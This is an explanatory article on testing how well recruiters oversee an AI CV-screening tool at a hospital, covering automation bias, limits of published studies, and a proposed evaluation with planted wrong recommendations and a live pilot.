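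The best method included a description of the hiring manager's preferences, drawn from a conversation in which the manager described the ideal candidate. Adding this description to the language model's basic instructions raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.660, and adding examples of previously accepted candidates raised it to 0.685. Using the manager's preferences makes sense if the task is to predict the manager's choices, but Sood doesn't claim that those choices are optimal or unbiased. If a manager dislikes career changers, an AI that rejects them would score higher.

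Hiring records can also mislead when interview places are limited. If the hospital has room to interview only ten of its 60 suitable applicants, its records will show the other 50 as failures. If the biology graduate is among them, a reviewer who wanted to advance that applicant will appear to have made a mistake. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns against coding unobserved outcomes as negative. It recommends testing a score against later, job-relevant results, not only against recruiters' judgments, and adds that even a perfectly consistent score can measure the wrong thing.

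Job performance is closer to what the employer wants to know, but data on it is scarce. If the hospital fills 20 vacancies a year with 400 applicants each, it will learn how 20 people perform out of 8,000. Those 20 are also unrepresentative, because applicants with low scores get hired only if something else about them impressed people. The hospital could therefore find that low scorers do well and wrongly conclude that the score is useless. The random sample from below the cutoff helps by giving some low scorers a chance of an interview, but the hospital will still never learn how most rejected applicants would have performed.

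People may not agree on what counts as fair. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether an employer's overseer is bound by the vendor's interpretation of fairness, and argue that an unstable standard makes automation bias hard to prove. A reviewer who follows a recommendation that looks unfair might have trusted the system too much, or might sincerely share the vendor's view of fairness. They think expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias.

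Researchers testing a screen can avoid much of this difficulty by asking reviewers a narrower question, such as whether a CV documents two years' work with patient records. Two people can usually agree on the answer, even if they disagree about who would be the better analyst. The result then measures whether the screen helps reviewers read applications correctly, which is reasonable to expect of an interface.

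### From short experiments to a recruiter's job

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants or crowd workers, and about half of the 22 describe this as a limitation. A crowd worker may miss that "Diplom" is a German degree, which an experienced recruiter would spot. Recruiters may also have habits that crowd workers lack, such as a quick way of working through a list. Results from lay participants could therefore understate or overstate how well recruiters would do, and it's hard to know which in advance.

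Short sessions are probably the bigger problem. In an hour, participants don't develop the carelessness that can follow months of good recommendations, and they have no manager pressing them to fill the vacancy. They also pay more attention to a screen when it is new. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI. This lets researchers choose when the AI is wrong, but they may make its mistakes too obvious or spread them too evenly. A real system tends to repeat a mistake, for example with every two-column CV, so a reviewer could learn to look for it. Researchers can keep the mistakes realistic and the test controlled by showing every reviewer the same saved recommendations from a real system.

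Studies also test features one at a time, while products combine them. In Raees and Papangelis's summary, measures that make people think before accepting advice had a positive influence on reliance, and uncertainty displays had no effect. These findings don't show what happens when one screen has both. A reviewer might use the uncertainty display to decide which files deserve thought, or the extra thinking might leave her no attention for the display. Five features that can each be on or off make 32 screens, too many for the hospital to compare separately. It could first test the complete new screen against the old one, then remove features one at a time to see which matter.

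Trust ratings can't replace any of these tests, because they measure reviewers' attitudes and not how much they rely on the system. A reviewer can distrust a system and still follow it because she has no time to check. The managers in Kalff and Simbeck's study preferred the dashboard with ranking criteria, although they understood it less well. The hospital should ask about trust after the task and compare the answers with what each reviewer did. It should treat a rise in trust as an improvement only if sensitivity has risen too.

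### A test for the hospital's new screen

A hospital that wants to replace a screen showing a score and a summary with one showing evidence for each requirement could start with a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues. They worked the example out on paper but did not test it. In it, an AI transcribes recorded video interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and the errors can lower their ratings. The hiring manager sees a warning when the audio or transcript is poor, and can ignore the AI's rating.

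The example specifies a fault, the people it harms, the sign that should reveal it and the action that should follow. The hospital can specify the same four things for CV screening and plant 20 wrong recommendations among 100 anonymised applications from a closed vacancy.

| Fault | Wrong recommendation | Files | What should reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing error loses the line about SQL | Reject | 4 | The original CV |
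| "Admissions database" not matched with "patient records" | Reject | 4 | The closest passage |
| Three years' experience ignored because there is no degree | Reject | 4 | The "or" in the requirement |
| Quotation stripped of context | Advance | 4 | The full sentence |
| Contrary form answer left out | Advance | 4 | The form |

Two experienced recruiters first judge every requirement in all 100 files without seeing the AI's output or each other's answers. A third settles disagreements, and the hospital replaces any file that remains ambiguous. Some of the 80 files with correct recommendations should also have messy layouts. Otherwise, reviewers could score well by overruling the AI whenever a CV looks badly parsed.

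The test needs about 25 recruiters. Each judges 40 files on the old screen, 40 on the new one and 20 without AI, and never sees the same file twice. If the hospital rotates the files and the order of the screens, every file gets ten judgements on each screen and five without AI. Each screen gets 1,000 decisions in total, including 200 on wrong recommendations. Decisions by the same person or about the same file tend to be alike, so the analysis has to account for this, and the results will be less precise than 1,000 independent decisions would give.

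At three minutes per file, each recruiter needs five hours, preferably spread over several days, and the whole test takes 125 hours. Few hospitals could manage this alone. The vendor could pay for it, or several employers that use the same product could share the work, with someone other than the vendor holding the answers.

Before the test begins, the hospital should write down what result would justify the new screen. It might require at least a quarter fewer false rejections, with no more than 30 extra seconds per file and no fall in sensitivity. It should also record underreliance, trust and the selection-rate ratio between groups, but it shouldn't choose the deciding measure after seeing the results.

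The time limit matters because reviewers who run out of time leave files unread. If a reviewer has four hours for 80 files, she can read them all on screen A at three minutes each. On screen B, at four minutes each, she reads only 60, and the AI's recommendation stands for the other 20. If the AI is wrong about a fifth of the files in each group, screen B's overreliance rate, the share of wrong recommendations that stand, is 40% for the files she read but 55% for all 80.

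When a recruiter misses a planted error, the log can help show where the process failed. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether the information was available and whether the overseer noticed it, interpreted it correctly and could intervene. If the form answer was never on the screen, the display needs changing. If she opened it but didn't see the contradiction, a clearer comparison might help. If she saw the mistake but gave up because an override needed a manager's approval, a better display wouldn't help. Short interviews afterwards can distinguish between cases that look the same in the log.

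A screen that passes should next go through a live pilot that randomly assigns each vacancy to that screen or a comparison screen. The hospital would hold rejection emails for a day, read a random sample of applications from below the cutoff for every vacancy, and not tell interviewers which screen the reviewer had used. With 20 vacancies a year, only ten would get each screen, so the pilot could detect a serious fault but not a modest improvement.

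When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for the hiring example, they noticed that having two designated overseers could make it unclear who was responsible. The hospital should therefore make a named person outside the recruiting team responsible for checking results across vacancies and stopping the pilot if necessary.

After three months, the hospital should give the same recruiters a fresh set of files with planted errors, because the new screen will be routine by then. It should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, even if the screen looks the same.
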